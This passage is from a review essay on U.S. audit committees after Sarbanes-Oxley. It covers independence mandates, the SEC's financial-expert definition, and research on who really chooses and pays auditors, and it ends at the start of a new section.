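Robert Prentice and David Spence, two other legal scholars, gave the most direct reply in 2007. They argued that Congress had passed Sarbanes-Oxley to make accounts more accurate and restore confidence, so studies of profits and share prices were irrelevant. They conceded that Congress had spent little or no time on the research, but found that, on balance, studies linked independent boards and audit committees with more accurate reporting. *The Institutional Appetite for "Quack Corporate Governance"* (Davis 2015, *Columbia Business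 Law Review*), which reports their argument, notes that some of the supporting studies came after the Act and that Romano had counted others.

They are right about the purpose, which excludes four of Romano's sixteen studies. The remaining twelve divide almost evenly, a much less lopsided split than ten against five. Davis's own summary wrongly describes all sixteen as studies of misconduct in financial reporting.

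Others have questioned whether comparisons between companies can detect the benefit. Jeffrey Gordon suggested that independent boards improve reporting across the whole market, so companies without them benefit too. Jill Fisch argued that a monitoring board's main job is to deter wrongdoing, and nobody can observe the frauds that executives didn't attempt. Davis reports both arguments with some sympathy. They are good reasons not to treat a missing correlation as proof that independent boards don't work. But they also make the claim that these boards work very hard to refute, and a defender of almost any governance rule could use them.

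Davis added new data showing that institutional investors, defined as those managing at least $100 million, held larger shares of companies that scored well on internal governance. One of the scores came from Institutional Shareholder Services, a firm that advises investors on voting, and gave considerable weight to audit committee independence. Davis argued that these investors bear the cost of bad rules and know their own interests better than legislators or professors do, so their preferences deserve more weight in the debate.

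This is some evidence that professional investors don't regard independent boards as a costly burden. But, as Davis acknowledged, the data do not directly test whether investors favour companies with independent audit committees. Fund managers might also be following the ratings to protect themselves from criticism, though Davis considered and rejected that explanation. Even so, investors can sincerely prefer something that does not work, and Davis also cited research by Daines, Gow and Larcker, who found that commercial governance ratings were of little use in predicting restatements or shareholder lawsuits.

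### Why later data have not settled it

Before the mandate, companies chose how independent their audit committees would be. *Economic determinants of audit committee independence* (Klein, 2002) reports that larger boards and more independent boards had more independent audit committees, while fast-growing companies and those with repeated losses had less independent ones. Companies losing money also have more reason to manage their earnings, so differences in accounts between companies with different committees may be due to the losses. Klein's earnings study controlled for losses and growth, but it could not control for every difference between companies.

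The character of the chief executive is harder to measure. *Economic Determinants of Audit Committee Composition and Activity*, an earlier working paper, found that boards with stronger CEOs were more likely to put insiders and directors with business ties on the audit committee, and that those committees met less often. A domineering CEO might produce both a weak committee and unreliable accounts, in which case replacing the committee's members would not remove the cause. Romano pointed out that this kind of selection would weaken the case for a mandate, because a badly run company would not become well run by being forced to copy a well-run company's committee.

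The Section 301 mandate left researchers with little to compare, although forcing companies to change whether they wanted to or not might have helped them. Once every listed company had a fully independent committee, no listed companies without one were left for comparison. Researchers can compare the same companies before and after 2004, but the same Act also made executives certify their accounts and took away much of auditors' consulting work. The exchanges had already required nearly full independence since 1999, so Section 301 changed one seat or none at many companies, and a study would have to isolate the effect of that seat.

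The limited evidence from after the Act is not encouraging. In a study publicised by the American Accounting Association, Jong-Hag Choi, Heesun Chung and colleagues examined a large number of distressed American companies and found that most had engaged in opinion shopping. This means hiring or keeping an auditor partly for the opinion it is likely to give. Opinion shopping reduced the companies' chance of a going-concern opinion and was associated with more misstatements, and Sarbanes-Oxley had done little to change this. If auditors still gained by giving companies the opinions they wanted, having legally independent directors appoint them had not removed the incentive the Act targeted.

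Committees still differ in ties that the law doesn't count, so some researchers have studied those. Bruynseels and Cardinaels (2014), in *The Audit Committee*, distinguished members' friendships with the chief executive from their professional connections. Companies with the friendship ties bought fewer audit services and managed their earnings more, and their auditors were less likely to issue going-concern opinions or report weak internal controls. The professional connections seemed harmless. A CEO who appoints friends may differ in other ways from one who does not, so the selection problem remains. But the result suggests that passing the legal tests is not enough, and that a company that wants an independent committee should also check whether members are friends with the chief executive.

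## The financial expert rule and whether expertise helps

A director can pass every test of independence without being able to read a balance sheet. Congress addressed this in Section 407 of Sarbanes-Oxley, but much less strictly than it addressed independence. A company can lose its listing if its audit committee members aren't independent, but if the committee has no financial expert, the company only has to disclose that and explain why.

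### A duty to disclose

Congress left the SEC to define a financial expert but listed what the agency had to consider. According to the U.S. Code's *Disclosure of audit committee financial expert*, the list included an understanding of accounting principles and of what audit committees do, and experience with internal controls and with preparing or auditing the accounts of comparable companies. Congress had in mind people who had learned these things as accountants, auditors or senior finance staff.

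The SEC (2003) adopted its rule in January 2003, and most companies first had to comply in annual reports for financial years ending on or after 15 July. A company with an expert must name that person and say whether he or she is independent of management. The independence statement matters mainly at unlisted companies that Section 407 covers and Rule 10A-3 does not. The whole board must decide who qualifies, and can't just list every audit committee member's qualifications instead. It also can't count several members' combined knowledge as equivalent to one expert, because Congress asked for "at least 1 member" who is an expert.

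Many commenters objected to naming the expert, fearing that the title would attract lawsuits and deter good candidates. The SEC kept the requirement but added a safe harbour. The title gives the expert no greater duties or liability than other committee members have, and does not reduce those of the other members. It also does not make the person an "expert" under Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, which can hold professionals liable for material they vouched for in a share offering. The safe harbour makes the post easier to fill, but it also means the title adds no legal penalty for an expert who misses accounting manipulation that other members could not have spotted.

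According to figures from the recruitment firm Spencer Stuart, 91 percent of S&P 500 boards identified at least one financial expert in 2004, up from 21 percent in 2003 (Governance Intelligence, *Corporate directors don their green eyeshades*, 2005). Much of this jump was probably labelling, since boards had little reason to designate anyone before the rule took effect. *Audit Committee Financial Expertise and Earnings Management* (Badolato, Donelson and Ege, 2013) looked at the careers of committee members across a broader range of companies and found a slower change. People with financial expertise made up 48.7 percent of the average audit committee in 2001 and 59.5 percent in 2008.

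### How the definition widened

The SEC's first proposal, in October 2002, closely followed Congress's list and would have limited the title largely to accountants and former finance chiefs. The proposal drew more comments than any other part of the package. Ford Motor wrote that it would "dramatically limit the pool" of suitable candidates, according to the Los Angeles Times' *SEC to Redefine 'Financial Expert'*. Small companies expected to have particular trouble finding anyone who qualified. Commenters warned that in industries with unusual accounting, such as insurance, most people with comparable experience would have ties to a competitor. Others argued that committee members oversee the accounting rather than do it, and can hire specialists.

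The commissioners gave way. One of them, Cynthia Glassman, told the newspaper that they wanted to "capture luminaries like Warren Buffett, Alan Greenspan and Paul Volcker". Greenspan was chairman of the Federal Reserve and Volcker was a former chairman. Buffett, though now a model for an audit committee expert, thought that audit committees couldn't audit.

Suppose a company wants to name a venture capitalist as its financial expert. She has analysed other companies' accounts for twenty years and sat on several boards, but has never prepared or audited accounts herself. An expert needs all five attributes under either definition.

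| Subject | Proposed definition | Final definition | The investor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accounting principles and financial statements | Understanding | Understanding | Passes both |
| Estimates, accruals and reserves | Experience applying the principles to items like the company's own | Ability to assess the general application of the principles | Fails the first, passes the second |
| Work on financial statements | Experience preparing or auditing statements with comparable issues | Experience preparing, auditing, analysing or evaluating statements of comparable complexity, or actively supervising people who do | Fails the first, passes the second |
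| Internal controls over reporting | Experience | Understanding | Probably fails the first, passes the second after learning how controls work |
| Audit committee functions | Understanding | Understanding | Passes both |

The proposed rule would have excluded the investor, but the final rule lets the board name them as its financial expert. The SEC reasoned that investors and analysts, who read accounts sceptically for a living, would be well prepared to question management and the auditor.

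The final rule also sets out four routes by which a person can acquire the attributes:

- education and experience as a finance chief, controller, accountant or auditor, or in a similar job;
- active supervision of people in those jobs;
- experience overseeing or assessing how companies or accountants prepare, audit or evaluate accounts, as a banking regulator might;
- "other relevant experience", which the company must briefly list.

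A degree in accounting is not enough without experience. Nor does past service on an audit committee qualify anyone automatically.

A retired chief executive could qualify through the second route, but the SEC warned boards not to presume that one does. An executive who worked through difficult accounting questions with the CFO may qualify, but one who ran operations and left the accounts to others should not. The board makes this judgment and has to describe the person's experience only when it relies on the fourth route, so investors can't easily tell whether a chief executive was closely involved in the accounting.

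### Three kinds of expert

Researchers usually divide the people who meet the SEC's final definition into three groups. Accounting experts have prepared or audited accounts. Finance experts, such as analysts and investment bankers, have used accounts in their work. Supervisory experts, typically former chief executives, have managed people who prepare accounts. If only accounting experts improve financial reporting, the SEC was wrong to widen its definition.

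Investors seemed to prefer accounting experts. DeFond, Hann and Hu (2005), in *Does the Market Value Financial Expertise on Audit Committees*, studied 702 outside directors who joined audit committees before the Act's rules took effect. They measured how far each company's share price moved beyond what the wider market would predict (its abnormal return) over the three days around the announcement. Share prices rose when the new member was an accounting expert and did not react to other financial experts. The gains came mostly at companies whose governance was already strong. These returns show what investors expected from an appointment, not what the director went on to do, and a company that appoints an accountant may also be signalling other improvements.

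Krishnan and Visvanathan (2008), in *Does the SOX definition of an accounting expert matter?*, measured conservatism in company accounts, the practice of recognising bad news sooner than good news. Across 929 company-years from S&P 500 companies before the Act, companies with more accounting expertise on the committee had more conservative accounts. The relation disappeared when non-accounting experts were also counted. Again the result depended on the rest of the board, and accounting experts made no difference where the board was weak.

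Dhaliwal, Naiker and Navissi (2010), in *The association between accruals quality and the characteristics of accounting experts*, used 770 observations from after the Act. Accruals quality, which is roughly how reliably accruals turn into cash, was better where committees had accounting experts. Finance experts, such as investors and analysts, added to this, apparently because their knowledge of business and industry complemented the accountants' technical knowledge. Supervisory experts, such as former chief executives, did not. The evidence was therefore better for excluding former chief executives than for excluding investors and analysts, though the SEC had let both groups qualify as financial experts.

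The selection problem affects all of these studies too, since a company with careful accounts may find it easier to recruit an accountant.

### Expertise without standing

A committee member's financial expertise does not help much if management can ignore their objections. Badolato and colleagues (2014) tested this with 29,074 company-years from 2001 to 2008, identifying irregularities from settled accounting lawsuits and from government actions alleging fraud or other intentional misconduct. They found no detectable relation between expertise alone and irregularities. Three earlier studies, including one by Abbott, Parker and Peters, had found less fraud or fewer restatements where committees had financial experts, but all three used small samples from before the Act.

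The result changed when they accounted for status. They compared each committee with its CEO and CFO on three measures: seats on public company boards, seats on private company boards and degrees from elite universities. A committee had high relative status if it was in the upper half of the sample on all three. When a committee had both expertise and high relative status, irregularities were 0.5 to 1.3 percentage points less likely, compared with an average rate of 2.8 percent. The combination was unrelated to honest accounting errors, which fits the idea that a high-status committee deters deliberate misreporting.

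The 0.5-point figure is less reassuring than it looks because it applies only when every committee member is an expert. It is the sum of two estimates. High status by itself went with 2.1 points more irregularities, and its combination with expertise went with 2.6 points fewer. If the second estimate shrinks roughly in proportion to the share of experts, status begins to help once about four in five members are experts, but the average committee had fewer than three in five.

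Their breakdown by type also conflicts with the earlier studies. Only supervisory expertise, combined with high status, was associated with fewer irregularities, while accounting expertise was not. The two sets of results may concern different tasks. Technical knowledge helps a member judge an estimate that management is willing to discuss, but executives hide fraud. One audit committee chair, whom Badolato and colleagues quote from an interview study, thought detecting it was "totally beyond the competency" of any member. A former chief executive may be harder to intimidate, so managers may be less inclined to attempt fraud.

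If this is right, Section 407 had an awkward side effect, because accounting experts tended to have lower status than other directors, and the relative status of audit committees fell between 2001 and 2008 as more accountants joined. But board seats and elite degrees are crude measures of authority, and a retired auditor with neither may be willing to argue with a CFO.

### Powerful chief executives and the choice of expert

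Management may also influence whether the committee gets an accounting expert. In *CEO power and the strategic selection of accounting financial experts*, Bedford, Ghannam and colleagues (2023) studied 21,039 company-years from 2006 to 2017. They scored each CEO from 0 to 12 for signs of power, such as chairing the board, having founded the company, long tenure and social ties to members of the committee that nominates directors. On average, a company had a 13 percent chance of adding an accounting expert to its audit committee in a given year. Each extra point of CEO power reduced this chance by about one percentage point. Moving from the 25th to the 75th percentile of CEO power cut it from 13 percent to about 10.

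When companies with powerful CEOs did appoint accounting experts, they chose ones with lower status and closer social ties to the CEO. They were also slightly less likely to have an accounting expert chair the committee. These choices seem to have affected the accounts. Powerful CEOs were more likely to use accruals to match analysts' profit forecasts or beat them by a cent or less, but only where the committee's accounting experts were weak by these measures.

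Another possible explanation is that good accountants avoid domineering chief executives. Bedford and colleagues could not observe refused invitations, so they looked for indirect signs. Some states make it harder for shareholders to sue directors, which should make accountants less wary of joining a risky board, but the relation between CEO power and accounting expertise was no weaker in those states. Accounting experts were also less likely to leave companies with powerful CEOs, and those companies paid them less. None of this suggests avoidance, though the study compares different companies and can't establish that the CEOs caused the difference. In an earlier interview study that the paper cites, however, 73 percent of directors said that CEOs influenced the selection of audit committee members.

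Outside pressure can lead a company to add accounting expertise to its audit committee. After the online discount company Groupon had to restate its accounts in 2012, critics pointed out that its audit committee had no accounting expert. Within months Groupon had appointed Robert Bass, a former vice chairman of the accounting firm Deloitte, to chair the committee.

### Former partners of the company's own auditor

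Former accounting firm partners like Bass are the clearest examples of accounting experts, but some of them later oversee the firm where they made their careers. Sarbanes-Oxley requires a one-year gap before a former employee of the auditor can join the committee, and the stock exchanges require three years before a director counts as independent. The federal independence tests concern ties to the company, so a former partner who has cut all financial links with the auditor can serve once the waiting period ends.

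*Affiliated Former Partners on the Audit Committee* (Christensen, Omer and colleagues, 2019) studied 22,840 company-years from 2004 to 2012 at clients of the four largest accounting firms. In 6 percent of them, the committee included a former partner of the company's current auditor. The researchers weighted the other companies so that, on average, they matched this group in size, profitability, auditor tenure and other respects.

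Companies with a former partner of their auditor on the committee had 35 percent lower odds of dismissing that auditor in the following year. They also had 21 percent lower odds of later having to restate that year's accounts, and they paid about 3 percent less for the audit, which is evidence against favouritism. Former partners of other large firms had no detectable effect on restatements, although they presumably knew just as much accounting. Christensen and colleagues think that knowing the auditor's methods and terminology improves communication and makes the audit more efficient. They suggest that long waiting periods may keep useful people off committees.

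This calls for caution because a restatement happens only if somebody finds the error, and the auditor and the committee are well placed to find it. If they trust each other too much, fewer restatements could mean that fewer errors were found. The paper discusses a study of Chinese companies that found worse audits where auditors had social ties to the committee, though not among clients of the four largest audit firms. The Center for Audit Quality, an organisation of audit firms, funded Christensen and colleagues' research, and its members benefit if former partners can join committees sooner. The results are still a good reason not to assume that every tie to an auditor makes for a worse audit.

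### Should the definition be narrower?

The argument over the definition resumed in 2015, when the SEC asked whether it should change the qualifications for audit committee members. Dennis Beresford, a former chairman of the board that sets American accounting standards, urged the SEC to revisit the definition. He complained that counting supervision as experience had allowed too many people to qualify without the necessary knowledge of accounting and auditing.

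*Audit Committee Expertise*, a doctoral dissertation by Szerwo (2017), tested the assumption behind such requests on data from 2006 to 2014. Companies with accounting experts had better accruals quality and fewer serious weaknesses in their internal controls. So did companies with other designated experts, and the difference between the two groups was not statistically significant. Neither kind of expert was associated with fewer restatements. Former audit partners did no better than the rest.

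Szerwo then separated experts by when they had first joined any listed company's audit committee. Former audit partners who had done so before Sarbanes-Oxley were the only group associated with better results on all three measures, even at companies that appointed them after the Act. Szerwo concludes that the experts companies recruited under the rule monitored less well than those boards had chosen voluntarily. The difference could also reflect experience, since people who first joined a committee before 2002 had spent longer learning the job. Either way, many of the studies that found benefits from accounting experts relied on people appointed before the rule, so they may be weak evidence about accountants whom a company appoints because it needs to name an expert.

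The evidence supports having some financial knowledge on the committee, but not returning to the SEC's first definition. That narrower rule would bring in more accountants, and recently appointed accountants have not outperformed the investors and former executives it would exclude. The evidence is stronger for experts who also have standing. In the two studies that tested for this, the gains from accounting expertise were concentrated at well-governed companies, and accounting experts without standing did not restrain powerful CEOs. A definition can't easily require standing, because it depends on the other people involved. There is little support for the disclosure duty itself, partly because, like Section 301, it reached nearly every company at about the same time. *Audit Committee Financial Expertise, Competing Corporate Governance Mechanisms, and Earnings Management* argues that companies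 should be free to choose their own combination of governance mechanisms, and a rule that lets a company explain why it has no expert at least allows that.

The SEC is now considering a weaker rule. *Enhancement of Emerging Growth Company Accommodations and Simplification of Filer Status* (2026), proposed in May and open for comment until 20 July, would extend lighter reporting requirements to many more companies. They could leave out the financial expert disclosure in their first year, according to Foley & Lardner's *SEC Proposes Reforms to Filer Status Categories and Expanded Disclosure Accommodations*. About 81 percent of public companies would qualify for lighter disclosure and would no longer need an auditor's report on their internal controls, according to King & Spalding's *SEC Proposes Reforms to Registered Offering Framework and Public Company Reporting Requirements* (2026). The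 change would affect companies where expertise may matter most, since Szerwo found that experienced former audit partners were generally more beneficial outside the S&P 500, where companies have fewer other monitors.

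## Who chooses and pays the auditor in practice

By the end of 2004, most listed American companies had an audit committee with the legal right to hire, pay and dismiss the outside auditor. Warren Buffett had predicted that auditors would still treat the chief executive as their client. Public documents are little help in checking this because companies don't have to disclose how they select an auditor. A committee that ran a demanding selection process can file the same paperwork as one that simply approved the finance department's preferred firm. Researchers have instead observed a selection process, interviewed the people involved, and looked for signs of management's influence in which firms were hired and what fees they charged.

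### One company's hiring round

*How Do Regulatory Reforms to Enhance Auditor Independence Work in Practice?* (Fiolleau, Hoang and colleagues, 2013) follows one company as it looked for an auditor under then-recent legislation that gave the choice to the audit committee. The partner in charge of the existing audit was due to rotate off, so the company issued a request for proposals, which invites accounting firms to bid. *The Auditor Selection Process* (Vandennieuwenhuysen, 2024), a doctoral thesis that reviews 91 studies of how companies choose auditors, adds several details about what happened next.

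All of the Big Four accounting firms (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC) submitted bids, and the company invited every bidder to present. The single point of contact was the vice president of finance, even though the winner would audit the finance department's work. The bidders' access to the company and the information passing between them and the group making the selection both went through this executive.

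The audit committee also took part. Its chair met every bidder and asked references how particular partners worked, and all its members attended the presentations. But the chair used the meetings to help bidders understand the CFO, and the committee thought its job was to monitor the search rather than lead it. So the bidders tried to assemble teams that would suit the CFO and offered to relocate staff, and the firms competing to replace the existing auditor sent their national chief executives to the presentations. Fiolleau and colleagues found that bidders tried to stand out by showing commitment to management rather than to the committee. The committee eventually delegated the decision to management, and the company changed audit firms.

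The company wanted an auditor with deeper expertise and said price was not its main concern. All four firms tried to show distinctive expertise, but neither management nor the committee saw any difference between them, and the company took the lowest bid. A committee that kept the decision for itself might have done the same, since bidders who seem equally expert can differ only in price and personal rapport. But it might have judged rapport differently from a CFO, who may get on best with a partner who causes little trouble.

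Fiolleau and colleagues studied a single company that had agreed to be observed. The case shows that a committee with the legal power to appoint the auditor can hand the choice back to management, but not how often committees do so. A comparison with private companies, which the committee requirements don't cover, suggests that the case was not an anomaly. Esplin, Jamal and Sunder (2018) studied eleven private Canadian companies that had recently hired an auditor, and top management made the choice in all of them. Only four used a request for proposals, but Vandennieuwenhuysen notes that the eleven companies' hiring rounds were otherwise much like the one Fiolleau and colleagues observed.

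### Tenders in Europe

European companies hold these competitions, usually called tenders, more often than American ones. Since 2016 European Union law has generally limited an audit firm to ten years with the same listed company, though extensions are allowed in some circumstances. KPMG's *Getting real value from audit tender process* (2018), a guide for audit committees, explains that the law also requires the company to judge bids by criteria fixed in advance and write a report on the outcome, which the committee must validate. The committee then gives the board its first and second choices, with reasons, and the company must be able to show regulators that the procedure was fair. In most countries the shareholders make the formal appointment.

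In September 2019, audit committee chairs from very large European companies met in Munich to compare their experiences of audit tenders. According to Tapestry Networks' *The audit tender process*, they were emphatic that the decision belonged to the committee. They also said that managers did most of the preparation. "You couldn't do this alone," one chair said. Managers drafted the request for proposals for the committee to review, assembled data for the bidders, arranged meetings, and planned how to evaluate the bids.

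The chairs saw the risk in this arrangement. One had noticed an almost subconscious bias when managers controlled the scoring. A bidder with the right industry background, for example, got "half a point more" on every answer, which would add up to twenty points over forty questions. The committee changed the scoring to prevent this. Another committee turned down a bidder because its lead partner and the company's chief accountant had worked together for many years and were too close. Both committees used their authority against the likely wishes of management, which did not happen in the round that Fiolleau and colleagues watched. But another chair said that the most important input came from the chief accountant, who deals with the auditor daily.

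Committee chairs have an interest in describing themselves as firmly in charge. EY, which competes for these audits, supports the network that published their remarks and had three senior people at the meeting. Vandennieuwenhuysen studied tenders at eight large Dutch companies, interviewing managers and audit partners as well as committee members, and read internal documents such as scorecards.

All eight companies set up a selection group to manage the tender and make a recommendation to the audit committee. The group normally included the committee's chair and the CFO, but most of its members were managers. Nearly all the companies relied on published guidance on running tenders, much of it written by firms in the bidders' own profession, and those with no experience of changing auditors copied it almost exactly. One CFO said that requests for proposals were now so alike that there was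 "little for the audit committee to add".

The scorecards mostly made the process formal and were not binding. Companies thought any of the Big Four could do a good audit, so they based the choice on whether managers and the proposed partner would work well together. Only one of Vandennieuwenhuysen's interviewees, a committee member, recalled a final presentation that had decided the outcome. Yet the companies made sure that the committee, not management, presented the result to shareholders. One audit partner explained that a listed company would not want even to appear to have let management decide.

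The Dutch companies and the chairs in Munich describe much the same division of labour. They differ over whose opinion counts in the end, and eight companies in one country are too few to settle that. The chairs' examples suggest that if managers are drafting the documents, the committee has to set the criteria and their weights itself before any bids arrive, and be ready to reject a bidder whom management likes. Reviewing a finished scorecard is too late, because management's bias has already affected the scores.

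A committee can also lose influence earlier, when somebody decides whether to hold a tender at all. The UK's Competition Commission, then the country's competition regulator, collected case studies of how British companies bought their audits. One company gave bidders wide access to its non-executive directors and to managers around the world, and scored them at every meeting. *Case study company F* describes a new finance director who stopped a tender his predecessor had begun, because a large transaction was coming and he wanted time to get to know the business and the existing auditor. Meanwhile, he gave possible replacements other kinds of work to see what they were like to deal with. In *Case study company B*, the finance director recommended whether to keep or change the auditor.

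The finance director at company F had sensible reasons. But if he decides when firms compete for the audit, and the candidates already work for him, they have a strong incentive to please him. American evidence in Vandennieuwenhuysen's review also suggests that executives influence the timing, since the arrival of a new CEO or CFO affects when in the year a company changes its auditor.

### Managers and the firms they came from

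Case studies can't show how common management's influence is. Dhaliwal, Lamoreaux, Lennox and Mauler (2015) looked for it in managers' past ties to accounting firms. Vandennieuwenhuysen reports their finding that managers were more likely to appoint auditors with whom they had a past affiliation. A manager's old firm should have no such advantage over its rivals if managers have no say in the appointment.

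This pattern does not prove that managers influenced the choice. An accounting firm with a strong oil practice in Houston will train many future finance chiefs of oil companies and also win many oil company audits on merit, so some of the advantage could exist without managers' influence. The test also misses managers who favour a firm for other reasons, such as friendship or a low fee.

Audit outcomes after these appointments are harder to interpret. Companies that hired a manager's old firm were less likely to receive a going-concern opinion, but they showed no consistent sign of worse audits. They did not have higher abnormal accruals and were no more likely to meet or beat analysts' profit forecasts.

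A manager's preference can be harmless. A manager who spent ten years at an audit firm knows its methods and which of its partners are good, and may choose it for the same reasons an independent director would. An auditor and a finance department that understand each other may also waste less time and catch more errors. Vandennieuwenhuysen found some evidence that audits were better when the partner's earlier experience matched the client's characteristics. Christensen and colleagues found fewer restatements where a former partner of the auditor sat on the audit committee, although a committee member has less to gain from a lenient audit than a CFO does.

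The going-concern result matters because a personal tie between a manager and an auditor would have the most influence when the company is close to failing. In an ordinary year, both may want accounts that nobody has to correct, but they want different things when the company is in danger. Measures such as accruals, taken mostly from companies in no such trouble, might miss a favour that an auditor grants only in a crisis. The result also fits the finding by Choi, Chung and colleagues that distressed companies kept shopping for favourable opinions after Sarbanes-Oxley. Fewer warnings could still be correct if an auditor who knows the managers well can judge better whether they will save the company. To find out, researchers would need to know how many of the companies without a warning later failed.

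Other studies of connected auditors are somewhat less reassuring. According to Vandennieuwenhuysen's review, Yu and colleagues (2020) found that audit quality fell when companies hired auditors with ties to their managers. Bowlin, Hobson and Piercey (2015) ran an experiment in which companies had to change auditors periodically. Auditors who could interact informally with managers put in less effort and were less sceptical of what managers told them. Two studies found that more independent audit committees reduce the influence of such ties, but Dhaliwal, Lamoreaux and colleagues did not.

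### Who sets the fee

Fees are more useful than appointments for detecting a conflict between management and the audit committee, because the two should sometimes want opposite changes in fees. Beck and Mauldin (2014), in *Who's Really in Charge?*, studied one such period, the recession of 2008 and 2009. Falling profits gave CFOs reason to press for cheaper audits. But the risk of business failure and manipulated accounts was rising, so auditors needed to do more work, and an audit committee looking after investors had reason to let them charge for it.

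Accounting Today's *Audit Committees Found to Have Little Influence on Audit Fees* describes how Beck and Mauldin used 9,214 company-years of data to compare audit fees in the recession with fees in 2006 and 2007. They measured the power of CFOs and audit committees mainly by length of service. Because CFOs work full time and committee members part time, they ranked CFOs and committees separately and divided each ranking into quarters. A CFO in the longest-serving quarter is two quarters ahead of a committee in the second-shortest.

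Fees fell by 4 percent overall. They fell by about 8 percent, or $160,000 on a $2 million audit, where the CFO was two quarters ahead of the committee, and did not fall where the committee was two quarters ahead of the CFO. The chief executive's length of service did not change this, and the pattern was the same for large and small clients of an auditor.

*Accounting Today*'s headline is more pessimistic than these numbers warrant. Long-serving committees protected the fee just as clearly as long-serving CFOs cut it, and Beck and Mauldin found that each side influenced the fee mainly when the other was weak. All these committees had the same legal authority, so something else must explain the differences in outcome. Seniority is a plausible explanation. It also fits the finding by Badolato and colleagues that financial expertise on a committee was associated with fewer irregularities only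 when the committee had high status relative to management.

Nobody observed the negotiations, however. A CFO who has been at a company for fifteen years may know which audit procedures are redundant, and a cheaper audit is not always worse. Mauldin pointed to other research linking downward pressure on fees with more misstatements, but that research does not show that these fee cuts did damage. Audit committee members who serve long enough to stand up to the CFO may also become friends with the chief executive.

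Mauldin did not think a stronger statute would help, because the existing one was already clear and old habits of influence were hard to break. She advised investors to look up how long the CFO and the committee members had served. This is easy to do, but it is only a rough guide to any single company.

Firms bidding for a new audit sometimes offer a first-year price below cost to win the client, a practice called low-balling. The committee chairs in Tapestry Networks' account distrusted very low bids because the bidder may have misunderstood the job or may plan to charge for extras later. They asked for detailed prices tied to specific work. One company adopted management's proposal to cap the advantage a bidder could gain from a price far below the others, which shows that executives do not always push for the cheapest audit.

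An audit partner in the Netherlands told Vandennieuwenhuysen that his firm started from the previous auditor's fee, which the client had to publish, and checked it against the firm's own estimate. If every bidder does this, the committee's power over the fee will be limited to choosing among similar bids.

### What auditors and committee members report

Cohen, Krishnamoorthy and Wright (2010) interviewed 30 audit managers and partners from three of the Big Four firms in 2006, and found that they still saw management as the main influence on the hiring and dismissal of auditors. The auditors did think that audit committees had improved a great deal. Committees that once met them two or three times a year now met them more than six times and asked harder questions. But some thought that chief executives were also taking more interest in the appointment than before, because they had realised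 how much an auditor could affect the business. About half said that discussions with the committee did not help to resolve disputes with management.

The American Accounting Association's *Corporate Governance and the Audit Process Revisited*, a summary of recent interviews with 21 Big Four partners, reports much the same, even with more than two or three years for habits to change. The partners, who averaged nearly 27 years of experience, described committees as more diligent, independent and capable than in the past, and said they often talked informally to the committee's chair between meetings. But they thought the CEO or CFO often had the most "actual influence" over hiring and firing the auditor. They also said they usually settled contentious accounting questions with management before the committee heard about them.

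These are the impressions of small groups, and auditors may overrate the influence of managers they see every day. But partners have little reason to exaggerate that influence, since their business depends on being independent of management. Their belief matters even if it is mistaken, because an auditor who thinks the CFO decides has reason to please the CFO.

Committee members describe their own role as larger. Beasley, Carcello, Hermanson and Neal (2009) interviewed 42 people serving on American audit committees. Many said they worked hard at monitoring and avoided joining committees that existed only for show, although the researchers found signs of both real oversight and ceremony. The two accounts of the auditor's appointment are closer than one might expect, and Vandennieuwenhuysen lists this study among those that show management's strong influence.

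Almer, Philbrick and Rupley (2014) surveyed and interviewed audit committee members about choosing an auditor for *What Drives Auditor Selection?*. The members took responsibility for the choice but said that management gave input. They relied on managers to tell them what the firm knew about the industry and whether a proposed partner was accessible, prompt and able to get answers from the firm's national technical office. A director who attends a handful of meetings a year can't easily find these things out alone. But most of this information is about service, and a committee that relies on management for it will hear little about whether the partner is willing to say no to managers.

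Vandennieuwenhuysen's review includes an exception. Jenkins and colleagues (2019) found that the audit committees of investment companies, which include mutual funds, had a substantial role in hiring and keeping auditors, while those of other public companies had a smaller one. Mutual fund directors were Buffett's prime example of deference, so the same kind of board may defer on one appointment and not on another.

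The best evidence that audit committees have real authority comes from auditor dismissals. *The role of audit committees in managing relationships with external auditors* (Hoitash and Hoitash, 2009) examined 2,393 US observations and found that, after Sarbanes-Oxley, companies were less likely to dismiss an auditor that had given them an unfavourable opinion. Stronger committees were also less likely to dismiss their auditors in general, and they demanded more thorough audit work.

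Dismissals may have fallen for other reasons. The Act came with several other reforms, and after Enron any company that fired its auditor over a bad opinion would have attracted suspicion. But the comparison between stronger and weaker committees does not depend on timing, and it is consistent with Carcello and Neal's earlier finding that more independent committees protected auditors from dismissal after going-concern opinions.

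The auditors' accounts and the dismissal figures can both be right, because hiring and firing make different demands on a committee. To choose well among four firms, a committee needs detailed knowledge, and management has most of it. To stop a dismissal, it only has to ask why the company wants to replace an auditor who has just delivered bad news, and then refuse. The power to stop a dismissal is arguably more valuable than the power to choose, since an auditor who is afraid of losing the client has a reason to keep quiet. On this reading, Section 301 gave committees a veto they can use, while management still takes most of the initiative.

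The veto protects the accounting firm's contract, but executives can get rid of a difficult partner without ending that contract. Vandennieuwenhuysen reports that McCracken, Salterio and Gibbins (2008) found that when a partner gets on badly with a client, the firm replaces them with one who suits the client better. A committee that counts only changes of firm would miss a case like the removal of Carl Bass from the Enron audit.

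### Whether investors believe it

Shareholders at many American companies vote on whether to ratify the committee's choice. Only about 2 or 3 percent of votes usually go against the auditor, which supports Philip Loomis's 1978 view that the vote was mostly symbolic. But studies in Vandennieuwenhuysen's review found that even small increases in opposition led audit committees to ask questions and were followed by more auditor dismissals. Opposition was higher where the auditor earned more from non-audit work, had served for a long time or had missed errors that the company later corrected.

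*The Impact of the Auditor Selection Process and Audit Committee Appointment Power* (Gold, Klynsmit, Wallage and Wright, 2018) tested whether investors care who holds the power to appoint the auditor. The researchers asked 118 experienced investment professionals whether they would recommend investing in a company. Some were told that the company had to change audit firms periodically, some that it had to hold a tender in which the existing auditor could bid again, and the rest that it could keep its auditor for as long as it liked. In each group, the company disclosed to some participants that its audit committee had high power over the appointment, and to the others that it had low power.

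A powerful committee made the professionals more willing to recommend the company, but only when they expected that it might change auditors. Compulsory rotation and tendering helped only when the committee was powerful, presumably because when management controls a forced competition, it gets another chance to pick a friendly firm.

The experiment measured opinions about an invented company, so it is evidence about whether auditors appear independent, not about the quality of audits. When companies could keep the same audit firm indefinitely, as they can in the United States, the professionals did not see the auditor as more independent because a committee had the power to appoint it. That result is awkward for the American rules, because the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which regulates auditors there, seriously considered making companies change audit firms periodically but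 decided to rely on strong audit committees instead.

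## Who receives the auditor's findings

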